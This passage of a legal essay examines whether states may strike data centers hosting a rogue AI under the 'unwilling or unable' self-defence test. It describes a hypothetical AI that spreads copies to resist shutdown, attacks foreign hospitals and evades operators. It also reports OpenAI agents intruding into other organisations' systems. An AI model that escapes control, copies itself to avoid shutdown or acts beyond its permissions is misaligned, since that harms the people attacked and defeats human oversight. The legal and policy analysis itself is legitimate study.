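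In November 2015, after the attacks in Paris, the Security Council adopted Resolution 2249, which called on states to take "all necessary measures, in compliance with international law" in the territory that Islamic State held. The resolution neither authorised force under Chapter VII nor endorsed any theory of self-defence, so governments with different legal views could vote for it. Germany then made a narrower argument in a letter of December 2015. It wrote that Islamic State occupied part of Syria over which the government "does not at this time exercise effective control", and that states under attack from there could defend themselves without Syria's consent. Belgium made a similar argument in June 2016.

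### Counting the states

In the best-known count, *Which States Support the 'Unwilling and Unable' Test?* (2016), Elena Chachko and Ashley Deeks looked for cases since 1945 in which a state had used force against a non-state actor abroad without the host's consent. They also included some general government statements. They classed a state as an explicit endorser if it had used the "unwilling or unable" language, and as an implicit endorser if it had given a similar justification in other words. They classed states that had used force without a clear legal position, or with a different one, as ambiguous cases.

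Their list, which they planned to keep updating, has ten explicit supporters, three implicit supporters, ten ambiguous entries and six objectors. Brunnée and Toope report nine ambiguous entries and four objectors in the 2016 version. The two additional objectors seem to be Brazil and Mexico. The ambiguous entries cover more than ten states because one groups the Gulf monarchies with Egypt, Iraq, Jordan and Lebanon.

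Two choices in the method raise the number of supporters. Chachko and Deeks classify each state by the most supportive position it has ever taken on the test, so Russia remains an explicit supporter although it called the American strikes in Syria illegal. They also do not count a state as an objector if it used force in similar circumstances before criticising others for relying on the test. They disclose both choices and call the list a resource, without claiming that it proves a rule of customary law. Quoting only the totals omits these qualifications.

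Brunnée and Toope reviewed the same evidence and found five states that supported the test, one of them doubtful. They gave most weight to formal letters to the Security Council.

| State | Chachko and Deeks | Brunnée and Toope |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Israel, Australia, Turkey | Explicit support | Clear support |
| United Kingdom | Explicit support | Ambiguous support |
| Germany | Explicit support | A narrower standard |
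| Belgium | Implicit support | A narrower standard |
| Canada | Explicit support | Ambiguous since it ended its air strikes |
| Russia | Explicit support | Ambiguous after its stance on Syria |
| Czech Republic | Explicit support | Unsure whether the test is customary law |
| France | Ambiguous | Never clearly supported the test |

Scholars disagree about whether Germany accepts the test, partly because they rely on different documents. In its request to parliament to deploy troops, the government said that Syria was "not able and/or unwilling" to stop the attacks, but in its letter to the Security Council it mentioned only Syria's loss of control over territory. Chachko and Deeks count the request as an endorsement. Corten reads the letter as invoking the test implicitly. Brunnée and Toope treat the letter as the official position and think it states a different, stricter rule. Their reading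 seems best, because a government writing to the Council knows that other states will hold it to its words.

Some of the apparent support is circular or misattributed. In January 2017 Britain's attorney general said that "a number of" states had confirmed the test, and he cited the Chachko and Deeks survey, which lists Britain among the supporters. In a 2016 policy document, the United States cited three letters as evidence of state practice but attributed Canada's letter to France.

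The same caution applies to states that joined the bombing. In *The Absence of Practice Supporting the “Unwilling or Unable” Test* (Opinio Juris, 2015), Kevin Jon Heller objects to counting Jordan, Bahrain, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Iraq as supporters because they attacked Islamic State in Syria. A state can bomb an armed group under any of several legal theories, or without relying on one. Heller's earlier *Do Attacks on ISIS in Syria Justify the “Unwilling or Unable” Test?* (Opinio Juris, 2014) disputed Deeks's view that the Syrian campaign was making the test "better settled as doctrine".

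### The objectors

Latin American governments have objected most explicitly. Chachko and Deeks list Cuba, Ecuador, Venezuela, Brazil, Mexico and Syria as objectors. In 2021 Mexico convened an informal meeting of Security Council members on the subject, and governments submitted written positions. Mexico rejected the test on the ground that its conditions "are not found within Article 51", which the drafters had deliberately kept narrow. Tsagourias cites statements from Brazil, China, Sri Lanka and Vietnam at that meeting as evidence that the test's status is unsettled. India, by contrast, said it was irrelevant whether an attack came from a state or a non-state actor.

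The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 states formed during the Cold War, declared in 2016 that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted". Brunnée and Toope give this considerable weight because so many governments endorsed it. That is probably too much weight, because the declaration doesn't mention the test, and Bahrain, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, all members, supported or joined the campaign in Syria. Still, it is hard to claim that the world has accepted a wider right of self-defence when 120 states have opposed one in general terms.

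In December 2015, the League of Arab States condemned Turkey's incursion into Iraq as a violation of Iraqi sovereignty. Turkey had defended the incursion by saying that Islamic State and Kurdish fighters threatened it from areas "beyond the reach of the Iraqi Government". Several members of the League were then bombing Syria without its government's consent. Corten concedes that their legal reasons are hard to determine, but the vote makes it hard to argue that these states tacitly accept the test.

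Critics have noticed that states have used the test only against countries in the Global South, and Brunnée and Toope find it hard to imagine France invoking it to attack militants in Belgium after the Paris attacks. They also think the test is unfair to a host that is trying and failing to stop an armed group, because that host must either consent to foreign force or suffer it anyway. They accept that a victim state cannot be expected to do nothing under attack, so they would narrow the test to hosts that have lost control of the territory concerned, or that harbour a group and refuse to act against it.

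### Why silence is weak evidence

A new rule of customary law needs practice that is widespread, representative and reasonably consistent, together with *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires or allows that practice. States can also change how a treaty is interpreted if their later practice shows that the parties agree on its meaning. Either way, the views of a few powerful states are not enough, even if nobody stops them from acting.

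Most governments said nothing about the legality of the American strikes in Syria, which supporters of the test can call acquiescence. The International Law Commission accepted in 2018 that a failure to react over time may be evidence of *opinio juris*, if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Those conditions were hard to meet in Syria. Syria itself, which had the most reason to object, made no formal protest against the American-led strikes for about a year, until September 17, 2015. It then told the Security Council that its critics were distorting Article 51. Corten thinks the delay helps explain why others kept quiet, since a third country has little reason to defend the sovereignty of a government that isn't defending it.

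A government that approved of the strikes on Islamic State in Syria may have thought them lawful for a reason other than the unwilling-or-unable test. It could have believed that Syria had tacitly consented, that Iraq's right of self-defence extended across the border, or that Islamic State had become something like a state. It might also have thought the strikes unlawful but welcomed them because of the target. Small foreign ministries do not publish a legal opinion on every bombing, and some depend on the country carrying it out.

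State practice is also recorded unevenly. A state that bombs a group abroad usually has to explain itself, but there is little record when a state suffers cross-border attacks and decides that it may not strike back. A collection of incidents in which states used force will therefore leave out much of the evidence for the narrower rule.

### India, Israel and Pakistan in 2025 and 2026

After gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir on May 7, 2025. India's foreign secretary said that Pakistan had taken no demonstrable step against terrorist infrastructure in the two weeks since the killings, and that India had exercised its right to respond, pre-empt and deter. This came close to accusing Pakistan of being unwilling to act, though India did not invoke the unwilling-or-unable test by name. Pakistan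 denied involvement in the killings, called the strikes an act of war and invoked Article 51 for its own response. Most governments urged restraint on both sides, but Israel openly supported India's right to defend itself and Turkey condemned the strikes.

Israel's attack on Hamas leaders in Doha on September 9, 2025 met much stronger opposition. It killed a Qatari security officer and missed the senior leaders. Qatar had hosted Hamas's political office for years with American agreement and was mediating between Hamas and Israel. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu compared the attack to the American pursuit of al-Qaeda after 2001, and said that if states harbouring terrorists did not expel them or bring them to justice, Israel would. On September 11, all fifteen members of the Security Council, including the United States, condemned the strikes in a press statement that did not name Israel.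 According to the White House, Netanyahu later told Qatar's prime minister that he regretted violating Qatari sovereignty and that Israel would not do so again.

The Council did not explain what law the attack had broken. Its members may have rejected the test, accepted it but doubted that Qatar was unwilling, or simply wanted to protect the negotiations. But Israel had claimed a right to strike groups in unwilling or unable host states since the 1970s, and its target was Hamas, the group responsible for the October 7 attack. Even so, its closest ally would not defend it. How far states tolerate the claim evidently depends a great deal on which country is hit.

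Pakistan bombed targets in Afghanistan in October 2025 and again in February 2026, and the Security Council debated the fighting in March. Pakistan claimed self-defence against the Pakistani Taliban, an armed group that it accuses the Afghan government of sheltering. The Afghan government denies this and complained that Pakistan had violated its sovereignty. India, which had bombed Pakistan in May 2025, declared its full support that October for Afghanistan's sovereignty and territorial integrity. Pakistan had denounced India's strikes, but its accusation against Afghanistan was much the same as the one India had made against Pakistan.

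When states' positions follow alliances this closely, they are poor evidence that any state feels bound by a common rule. States may take different positions because the facts differ, and each government would say that its neighbour shelters terrorists while it does not.

### How firmly the test stands now

The claim that non-state actors can commit armed attacks has much wider support than the test itself. Brunnée and Toope, who reject the test as existing law, accept that many more states have taken this view since 2001. The International Court of Justice's 2004 statement still contradicts it, and Brazil opposes it. The African Union has taken both positions. Its common position on hacking requires an armed attack to be attributable to a state, but its 2005 defence pact, which Tsagourias cites, includes armed force by non-state actors among acts of aggression. A government lawyer could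 defend either position in court.

The unwilling-or-unable test has not become customary law on the present evidence. Few states firmly support it, several supposed supporters have endorsed something narrower, and a substantial group rejects it. But it has not been discredited, and states that invoke it against a widely hated group may meet little resistance. The test is strongest where the host state has lost control of the territory or is openly protecting the attackers, because the American, German and Belgian positions overlap there.

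A functioning country whose technicians cannot identify the right servers falls well outside that overlap, because its government still controls the territory where the data center stands. Austria's position may help the victim state a little more. Tsagourias reports that Austria, in its 2024 paper on international law in cyberspace, treats a host's inability as part of what can make a non-state cyber operation an armed attack, though it doesn't say whether the response may target the group or the host.

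So far, the states that support the test have applied it to other countries. The United States has more computing capacity on its territory than any other country and could easily host a rogue AI. Its government would then have to decide whether it accepts the test when a foreign state says that American authorities are unable to act.

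## Judging whether a host is unwilling or unable to stop an AI

If the unwilling-or-unable test is law after all, and an AI in a foreign data center has done enough harm to count as an armed attacker, the victim state has to judge whether the host is willing and able to stop it. To stop an AI that runs in a data center, the host has to do four things.

1. Learn that the AI is there. The victim state can do most of this for the host by sending it network addresses, times and samples of the hostile traffic. The host needs somebody who can tell whether the evidence is plausible. It also needs the victim to send it, and a government that got its evidence by spying may be reluctant.
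2. Identify the machines. A network address usually leads to an operator, whose records connect it to a customer account and particular servers. A ministry can manage this without engineers of its own if it can make the operator search the records. The job gets much harder if the AI rents machines under many accounts or moves between them faster than the staff can trace it.
3. Order the operator to cut the power or the network. This takes legal authority and perhaps a few police officers. Cutting the electricity from outside may not be enough, because data centers keep batteries and generators for that event. Cutting the network ends the attacks on other countries but leaves the AI running.
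4. Confirm that the AI has stopped. Staff can check the servers they switched off, but it takes real skill to show that the AI has not moved to another customer's machines. The victim can help, since it will see whether the attacks continue.

A working government can learn of the AI and order the operator to stop it without much technical knowledge. Identifying the machines that run the AI and confirming that it has stopped take skill, but the operator's staff usually have more of it than any ministry does.

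A host that can't find the servers running the AI can still shut down the whole data center. A government might refuse because this would also cut off the bank payments and hospital records that depend on it. Such a host is better described as unwilling than unable, because it could stop the AI but considers the disruption too harmful. If the victim state considers that disruption an acceptable result of a missile strike, it can't easily argue that it would be an unreasonable result of a shutdown. A host that offers to shut down the building has offered nearly everything that a strike on it could achieve.

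### The four hosts

Ashley Deeks drew her five factors from conflicts with armed groups, but they separate the four hosts fairly well.

If the host cooperates, any dispute will be about its plan for stopping the AI. Suppose the host disconnects the data center from the internet within two hours but won't wipe the disks, because its prosecutors want the evidence. The victim has no case for force, because the disconnection ends the attacks from that building. The victim has a stronger case if the host says its courts need five days to approve a shutdown while hospitals abroad are losing power. A cooperative host can still count as unable if its procedures are too slow.

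A host that lacks the means to stop an AI can usually get them from somebody else. If it has no engineers, it can borrow them from the operator, the developer or the victim. If it has little hold over the foreign firm that runs the data center, it still controls the doors, the power line and the staff who live nearby. Deeks's factor about control came from places like Cambodia in 1970, where the government had lost the area. A government whose police can walk into the data center still has that control. A host is truly unable only in a worse situation, such as when a militia holds the district.

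Terranova collects several signs that other lawyers have suggested for judging a host's ability. Under Irene Couzigou's checklist, the victim asks whether the host criminalises the attacks, investigates them, and arrests, prosecutes or extradites the attackers. These questions are sensible for a government with an armed group on its territory, but they are nearly useless for an AI, because nobody can arrest or extradite a program, and a host with excellent prosecutors might not know how to clear a server. Another list includes frequent border conflicts, the host's reputation for obeying international law and a lack of resources. Of these, only the lack of resources obviously applies to an AI.

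A host that refuses outright to stop the AI is unwilling, but few governments would refuse so openly. A host might instead ask for more proof, announce an inquiry or offer to talk once the victim lifts its sanctions. A request for proof can be sincere, since the victim may have traced the traffic to the wrong country. But a sincere host could still disconnect the suspected servers while it checks, which is easy to do and to reverse. If it refuses even that while people are dying, the victim has good evidence that it is unwilling.

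Past dealings with a host government count for less when the threat is an AI than when it is an armed group, unless they concern the same AI. A government that has tolerated criminal hackers for years may have an understanding that they will leave its own people alone. It can't have such an understanding with a rogue AI, so it might want to stop the AI as much as the victim state does.

It is fair to judge a host that doesn't know an AI is attacking from its territory only after somebody has told it. A victim might argue that a government too poorly equipped to notice the attack is "unable", but almost no government would count as able by that standard. If OpenAI could miss what its own agents were doing to Hugging Face, a foreign ministry can hardly be at fault for missing a customer account in a rented server hall.

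### Who can give the order

Deeks's factors concern only the host government. Unlike a guerrilla camp, a data center is run by a company, and that company's home government may be able to give it orders. Richardson and colleagues build on a proposal that data center operators keep records of how AI companies use computing power and enforce government rules on those companies. An emergency order to disconnect a customer would be a blunter use of the same authority.

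They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services there. In an emergency, the company that runs the building can cut power to a room, while a cloud provider can often suspend a customer's account from its head office on another continent.

American companies account for 48% of investment value outside the United States, companies from the host's own country for 11%, and Chinese companies for 5%, including their sites in China. The researchers identified no operator for the other 36%. Among projects with a known operator, American companies ran about three-quarters of the value and domestic companies about a sixth.

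These shares cover existing and planned projects in 123 countries, and the researchers warn that public reports miss a good deal, especially in China. Domestic firms ran 10% of the projects by number, which is much closer to the American companies' share, so American companies are more likely to run big sites than smaller ones. The big sites are also the most likely places to find a large AI.

The American and Chinese companies rarely operate in the same countries. In the sample, 26 countries had only American operators, eight had only Chinese ones, and five (Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia) had both. A victim state that wants to reach an operator abroad will therefore often have to contact the US government, and sometimes the Chinese government.

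If the victim is the United States, it may not need the host government's help. If a rogue AI were running in one of the Amazon sites in the Gulf that Moffet and Travers discuss, an American court or agency could order Amazon to disconnect it, whatever the local government thought.

Brazil or Kenya would be in a more awkward position. If the AI runs on American-operated machines in the Emirates, Brazil has to ask the United States to act, and the United States may refuse. A strike would then hit the Emirates even though it was the United States that refused. The unwilling-or-unable test does not account for a third state's refusal. The necessity requirement does, at least to the extent that Brazil would have to explain why it had not asked the United States.

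An operator's home state cannot always force a shutdown. The host may have a law that forbids local staff to obey foreign orders, and its police, unlike the operator's head office, have physical access to the machines. A host that wants to shelter the AI could seize the building and lock the company out. That would end the remedy, but it would also be about the clearest proof of unwillingness a victim could get. If the operator is a domestic company, only the host has legal power over it, so the victim has to go back to asking the host to act.

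### How long to wait for an answer

The test requires the victim state to ask the host state to act and then give it a reasonable time to do so, but an AI might do its worst damage within hours.

The argument for skipping the request has old support. In Oppenheim's example of a border raid, which Gill and Tibori-Szabó cite, the threatened state need not ask first if the delay would add to the danger. An AI that can copy itself makes almost any delay dangerous. Lord Ashburton, who defended the burning of the *Caroline* for Britain in 1842, asked how long a government with a duty to protect its people could "be reasonably expected to wait". A country whose ventilators are failing could ask this with more force, because an AI can spread faster than the rebels in his case, who needed a steamer to cross the river.

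Secrecy is another argument against first asking the host to act, and the United States did not warn Pakistan about the bin Laden raid for this reason. An AI with access to the host's government email might read the request as soon as it arrived, and a sympathetic official might tip off the operator.

Asking the host to stop the AI is one of the quickest steps the victim state will take. Tracing the attack to a building may take days, and preparing a strike takes longer than a phone call, which the victim can make while it prepares. The operator could then disconnect the building within minutes of an order from the host, sooner than most missiles could arrive.

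The argument for not asking the host first, in case the request tips off the target, is also weaker than it was for bin Laden, who had no reason to leave his house unless someone warned him. An AI that can move to other machines may well have done so already, whether or not anyone warned it. If the victim state worries that the AI could read its email, it can send its ambassador to make the request in person.

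The best reason for a victim state to ask the host before using force is that it may have the wrong country, and the host can check the customer records faster than any foreign intelligence service. Daniel Webster wrote in 1841 that only a "clear and absolute necessity" could justify hostile acts on the territory of a country at peace. A victim that never contacted the host would have trouble showing that necessity.

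On balance, an AI's speed shortens the host's deadline for acting but seldom removes the need to ask the host first. A government could not clear guerrillas out of a jungle in two hours, but it could disconnect a named building in a city. Skipping the request seems defensible if the host government has already ignored warnings about the same AI, or if nobody can reach it because the AI has taken down the telephone network.

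Short deadlines can be unfair to small countries. Unlike a large country, a small one may have no officials on duty at three in the morning, so the victim can't infer the host's intentions from two hours of silence.

### Terranova's argument about poor states

In a 2023 article on this unfairness, Terranova predicts that AI will make many poor countries "unable" by default. Groups that want to attack can buy much of the hardware and software they need, but defences such as radar, interceptors and hardened buildings take a lot of money and labour. She therefore expects defences to lag behind, most of all in the least-developed countries, some of which still struggle to provide affordable broadband.

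She would therefore allow force only if the host refuses both to deal with the threat and to accept help. She relies on Craig Martin, who argues that "mere inability" should not justify force and that the victim must ask the host for consent. On his account, an unable host becomes unwilling only when it refuses consent.

Terranova imagines a terrorist group in a very poor country sending a swarm of drones to attack crowds in a rich one. The rich country must first offer help. The host may set limits, for instance by accepting technical assistance but no foreign troops, as long as the help it accepts could reasonably deal with the threat. Terranova would drop "unable" from the test everywhere. She considered dropping it only for AI and other new technologies but decided that two versions of the test would cause more confusion.

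Terranova's proposal would let the victim act without the host's approval if the two governments work together and the victim then decides that the permitted help is not enough. This partly answers the obvious objection, suggested by Deeks's worry about hosts that try and fail, that the victim's people die just the same when the host is willing to help. But the exception gives up much of what Terranova set out to protect. A willing host whose joint efforts with the victim have failed is in effect an unable host, and the victim still decides when they have failed. The proposal would still require the victim to offer help and try it first, which improves on the test but falls short of her claim that states would be at risk only if they refused aid.

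Her premise also fits drones better than data centers. A government facing a drone swarm has to detect it and shoot it down, whereas one with a rogue AI in a data center has to shut down a building whose address it knows. Richardson and colleagues found Chinese operators in Zambia and Senegal, both on the UN's list of least-developed countries. A ministry in either country might have no one who understands the AI, but it could send police to the building and call the company.

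Poor hosts are therefore less likely to be unable than Terranova fears, at least while the AI stays in a commercial data center. But victim states are still more likely to call a poor host unable than a rich one. As she points out, the test doesn't require anyone outside the victim's government to check its assessment, and a powerful state may not look closely at what a weak one can do.

Terranova writes about armed groups that use AI and concentrates on physical attacks, leaving hacking aside because few known cyberattacks, if any, have been grave enough. Writers have only begun to consider an AI that acts alone. In October 2026, *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, on the blog Future of Citizenship, asked directly how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI.

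The host's job is easier in one respect when no armed group is involved. If police seize a terrorist group's servers, its members can rent others, so the host has to find the people as well. If an AI acts alone and the host shuts down every machine it runs on, nobody is left in the country to start again. But the host cannot show good faith by arresting anyone, and the victim state cannot test the host's willingness by demanding that it hand over a suspect.

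The two governments may also misread each other because no human decided to act. Alpert argues in *US v China* that the OpenAI model's intrusion into Australian government servers raised for the first time the prospect of hostile acts with no political decision behind them. If neither the host state's officials nor its companies made such a decision, the officials may sincerely tell the victim that it is mistaken. To the victim, this looks the same as a denial from a host that is hiding something. The victim can best tell the two apart by giving the host evidence specific enough to check, such as a server address and a time.

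### When no state can stop the AI

Terranova allows that some states, "if not all", may be unable to keep AI attacks from leaving their territory, and that the victim may be no better at defending itself. Armed groups seldom create this problem for the test. Suppose copies of an AI are running in twelve countries, including the victim's own, and the AI returns by another route whenever a government removes it. No host can stop it, so the test would let the victim use force in any of the other eleven. The victim would presumably choose one with weak air defences and few allies. The chosen country's inability could not explain that choice, because the victim cannot stop the AI either.

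A victim may reply that a state attacked from several countries can begin with one of them. That is true against an armed group, which is usually weaker after it loses a base. But an AI may well be no weaker after it loses one of twelve sites, which bears on whether striking that site is necessary.

A host's inability gives the victim a reason to take over the host's job, but this assumes that the victim can do it better. As a fallback if states insist on keeping "unable" in the test, Terranova proposes that a victim reporting its use of force to the Security Council should have to show "greater ability" than the host, with facts about each state's resources and record against earlier threats. She argues that permitting futile force would be illogical.

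The proposal is right in principle but weak in practice. A victim state that cannot make the required showing, or whose own evidence suggests that the host is more capable than it is, only has to reconsider its other options and still makes the final decision itself.

Whether the host counts as unable also depends on which ability the states compare. The victim may have cruise missiles that the host lacks, but the host doesn't need missiles to turn off a data center in its own capital. The victim's greater ability to destroy the building should count only if the host's officials cannot get into it.

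A host is much easier to judge if the question is only whether it can stop the AI from operating on its own soil, even if copies keep running elsewhere. The United States' 2014 letter on Syria supports this narrow reading, since it described a government that could not keep attackers from using its territory. Most of the twelve countries could probably stop any copies in their data centers. They would have more trouble if the AI had spread to ordinary office and home computers and came back as fast as technicians removed it. Those hosts would be unable to stop it, but the victim state would be equally unable to stop it at home, and it would have no single building to strike.

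## Whether striking a data center could be necessary and proportionate

Where the victim state does have a single building to strike, and the host will not or cannot switch it off, it still has to meet two conditions that customary law attaches to every act of self-defence. The force must be necessary, which means that no other reasonable measure would stop the attack, and it must be proportionate. (This necessity is separate from the plea of necessity, which excuses a state for breaking an obligation when it faces grave peril.)

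The International Court of Justice applied the conditions of necessity and proportionality in *Oil Platforms*, probably its nearest case to a strike on a data center. In 1987 and 1988 American forces attacked Iranian offshore platforms after a missile hit one ship and a mine damaged another. The United States said that Iran had used the platforms to support attacks on shipping. The Court observed that the United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines and attacks on ships but never about military activity on the platforms, so it had apparently not thought destroying them was necessary. The Court also called the necessity requirement "strict and objective", which leaves little room for deference to the defending government. A victim state that bombed a data center it had never complained about would have the same difficulty showing necessity.

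Lawyers read proportionality in two ways. One compares the defender's force with the attack. The International Court of Justice did this with the American operation of 1988, in which the United States destroyed Iranian warships as well as oil platforms. It found the operation out of proportion to the mining of one warship that did not sink and on which nobody died. Many lawyers would instead compare the force with what it takes to end the attack, since a defender may need more force than the attacker used. This second reading suits an AI better, because an attack on hospital computers involves no explosives to compare with a missile. It also makes necessity and proportionality both depend largely on whether destroying the data center would end the attack.

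### What drones did to Amazon's cloud

The best evidence comes from the Gulf. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026 and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at neighbouring states. On March 1, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Shahed drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division. Soon afterwards a drone that hit nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, though it is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the data center.

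The drones started fires, and the firefighters' water did further damage. Authorities cut power to a cluster of Amazon's buildings, Reuters reported in *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. Amazon confirmed that the strikes disrupted roughly 60 of its services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*.

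Amazon designs its cloud to survive the loss of a building. It divides each region into at least three zones, set apart but within 100 kilometres of one another, so that one can take over from another. Mike Chapple, who teaches IT at the University of Notre Dame, said in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) that losing a single data center would be "relatively unimportant" to Amazon's operations. Losing several in one zone could cause serious problems. Halverson reported in *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech’s exposure* that the strikes significantly impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates region, while the third kept working under heavier traffic.

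In September, Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon had given up on restoring data that customers had stored only in one Emirati zone. Amazon's Bahrain region was effectively offline.

The same design that protects other cloud customers would protect a rogue AI that rents cloud machines. Customers who had put everything in an affected zone lost it, while those who had spread their work or moved it in time could carry on. An AI that resists being shut down would probably be in the second group even if it never planned for a missile, because spreading out also protects it against an operator who closes its account. Developers already run commercial models such as Claude and ChatGPT across several data centers, according to Vox, so the AI might be in many buildings before it escapes control.

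The victim's best reply is that an AI can store its weights on any ordinary disk but needs expensive processors to run many copies at speed. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, the servers and infrastructure for each gigawatt of AI capacity cost an estimated $50 billion or more, and AI data centers tend to be much larger than the ones that Iran hit. If the AI depends on one of these giant sites and cannot get comparable machines elsewhere, destroying the site could cripple it even though its weights survive. The victim would need evidence of that dependence. Most companies that rent out processors would not knowingly rent them to a rogue AI, but an AI that can open accounts under false names could still rent them.

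### RAND's options for an AI that has spread

If copies of a rogue AI are running all over the world, a government may want a measure that reaches all of them at once. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three such measures for the research organisation RAND. He assumed that the AI threatened catastrophe and had already spread worldwide or was about to, and he chose measures that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with global effect. He briefly considered missile strikes on computing sites but left them out because they would be hard to scale up worldwide.

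The most violent measure is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and circuits. At full strength, the pulse would put about 500 volts into a one-centimetre antenna, which can be enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The strongest part of the pulse covers a fairly small area, so Vermeer estimates that the United States would need 50 to 100 explosions to cover its mainland and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. The pulses would also wreck the power grids and networks that people need to fight the AI.

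Vermeer concludes that the electromagnetic pulse may not be a viable option. He thinks a government that knows where its targets are would probably do better with something less destructive, such as cutting power to a group of data centers or a region.

He then considers shutting down the internet, by three routes.

- **Traffic routing.** If the largest network companies all withdrew the routes that they announce to one another, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up routes of its own.
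- **Domain names.** Twelve organisations run the root servers behind the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day after the servers went dark. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.
- **Physical connections.** Engineers could disconnect the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and the main undersea cables, which would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic. Satellites and private links would still work. Closing every connection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

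Vermeer thinks the first two might be feasible for a while, but even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to hunt down the remaining copies without the internet.

The third measure is to send other AI systems against the rogue one. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", self-copying programs that would break into computers, modify themselves to survive there and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. He also describes a "hunter/killer" AI that would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. To win, the hunter might have to be nearly as independent as the rogue AI, and its makers could then lose control of it too. But it could have whole data centers to run on, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever machines it could find. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other measures, but still highly speculative.

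He concludes more generally that governments should plan together before a crisis and put most of their effort into prevention. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, reports a similar reaction among participants in a RAND exercise about a robot insurgency. Many of them thought that if a rogue AI had caused the cyberattack in the scenario, it had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

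These findings would not support a victim state's claim that a missile strike is justified because everything else has failed. If the AI has spread too widely for an internet shutdown to eliminate it, destroying one building will not eliminate it either. The nuclear pulse raises a further legal problem, because it would damage dozens of countries that host no copy of the AI and have not been asked to do anything about it.

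### What a missile adds to lesser means

For an AI in a known building, the alternatives to a strike are much more ordinary. The operator can suspend the AI's account without affecting other customers. If it cannot tell which account to suspend, it can disconnect the whole building from the network, and engineers can then study the AI while it runs. Cutting the power harms the other customers more, but leaves their machines and most of their data intact. The Emirati authorities cut the power during the fire at Amazon's site, so this is practical even during a war.

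These steps require the operator or the host to cooperate. Acting alone, the victim state could attack the fibre-optic cables outside the building, attack the electricity supply if it can also stop the generators, or hack the particular servers. Just Security suggests hacking as a way to disable military servers in shared data centers during wartime without a physical attack. But an AI that can break into a power company may be good at keeping intruders out, so the victim may have good reason to expect the hack to fail.

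The main advantage of a missile strike is that it can be carried out without anyone's permission and destroys the processors along with the disks. But it also destroys the access logs and customer records, which may be the only evidence of where the AI has sent copies of itself. A government that believes other copies exist therefore has a strong reason to want the building intact.

Under the necessity requirement, a victim state need not try every alternative while people are dying, but it must show why those it skipped would not have worked in time. That is practically impossible if the host state is cooperating, and hard if the host only lacks engineers, because foreign engineers could come in with its consent. It is easiest if the host has posted soldiers around the data center to stop anyone from switching it off.

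### An example with numbers

The effect of copies is easier to see in a calculation. The figures below are invented.

- The AI disrupts hospitals in the victim state. At full strength it causes five deaths a day. The hospitals need 30 days to isolate their systems, after which the deaths stop.
- It runs 1,000 copies, of which 600 are in the data center that the victim has found. Nobody knows where the other 400 are. Deaths rise and fall with the number of copies running.
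- The data center also serves two banks and a group of hospitals in the host state. A missile would kill six members of staff, and three patients would die because their doctors lost access to their records.

If nobody acts, 150 people die in the victim state. A missile that destroys the data center kills nine people, and the number it saves depends on what the AI can still do after the strike.

| Situation | Deaths prevented in 30 days |
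|---|---|
| All 1,000 copies are in the building, and no weights exist elsewhere | 150 |
| 600 copies are there, and the AI cannot replace them | 90 |
| 600 copies are there, and the AI replaces them steadily over three days | 4.5 |
| All 1,000 copies are there, but the AI restarts from weights stored elsewhere and recovers steadily over three days | 7.5 |

In the third situation, the missile at first prevents 60% of the five daily deaths, or three a day. That number falls to zero over three days, averaging 1.5 a day, so the missile prevents 4.5 deaths in total.

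Whether a strike saves more lives than it takes depends far more on how quickly the AI recovers than on how many of its copies were in the building. If the AI recovers in three days, the strike kills more people than it saves, even if every running copy was inside. Victim governments should therefore assess how easily the AI can find new machines, though they will be tempted to count the copies at a site instead because their engineers can measure that.

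The Court's "strict and objective" standard suggests that the victim needs positive evidence that the strike will work. The victim government will object that it cannot know which row applies. Even if the AI will probably replace the 600 copies, a chance of failure slightly above 5% would make the expected number of people saved exceed the nine killed. This is a serious argument, and a government whose citizens were dying might well find it convincing. As a legal rule, though, it would allow almost any strike, since nobody can rule out a 5% chance that an AI depends on a particular building. The government making the estimate would also be gambling with the lives of people in another country.

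Cutting the power would have the same effect on the AI as the missile in the third row, without killing the staff. A warning to evacuate would also save the staff, reducing the missile's death toll to three. But staff who have time to leave usually have time to switch off the data center first, unless the host stops them.

The assumption that deaths rise and fall with the number of copies is crude. If one copy is enough to keep a hospital's computers locked, destroying 600 of them saves nobody. If the copies in the building direct the others, destroying them could save many more people than the assumption implies. The law also does not decide proportionality by subtracting one death toll from another. But a victim state that could not estimate roughly where its case falls in the table would have trouble persuading anyone that its missile strike was necessary.

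### Which law governs the strike

Even a necessary strike has to comply with the rules on how force is used, which differ in war and peace. The law of armed conflict applies to fighting between states, and to sustained fighting between a state and an organised armed group. An AI is not a state. Software also cannot owe the duties that the law places on an armed group, such as caring for wounded enemies, even though a thousand cooperating copies may be better organised than many militias. It therefore seems that an AI acting alone cannot be a party to an armed conflict, and that its attacks on hospitals do not start one, however many people die.

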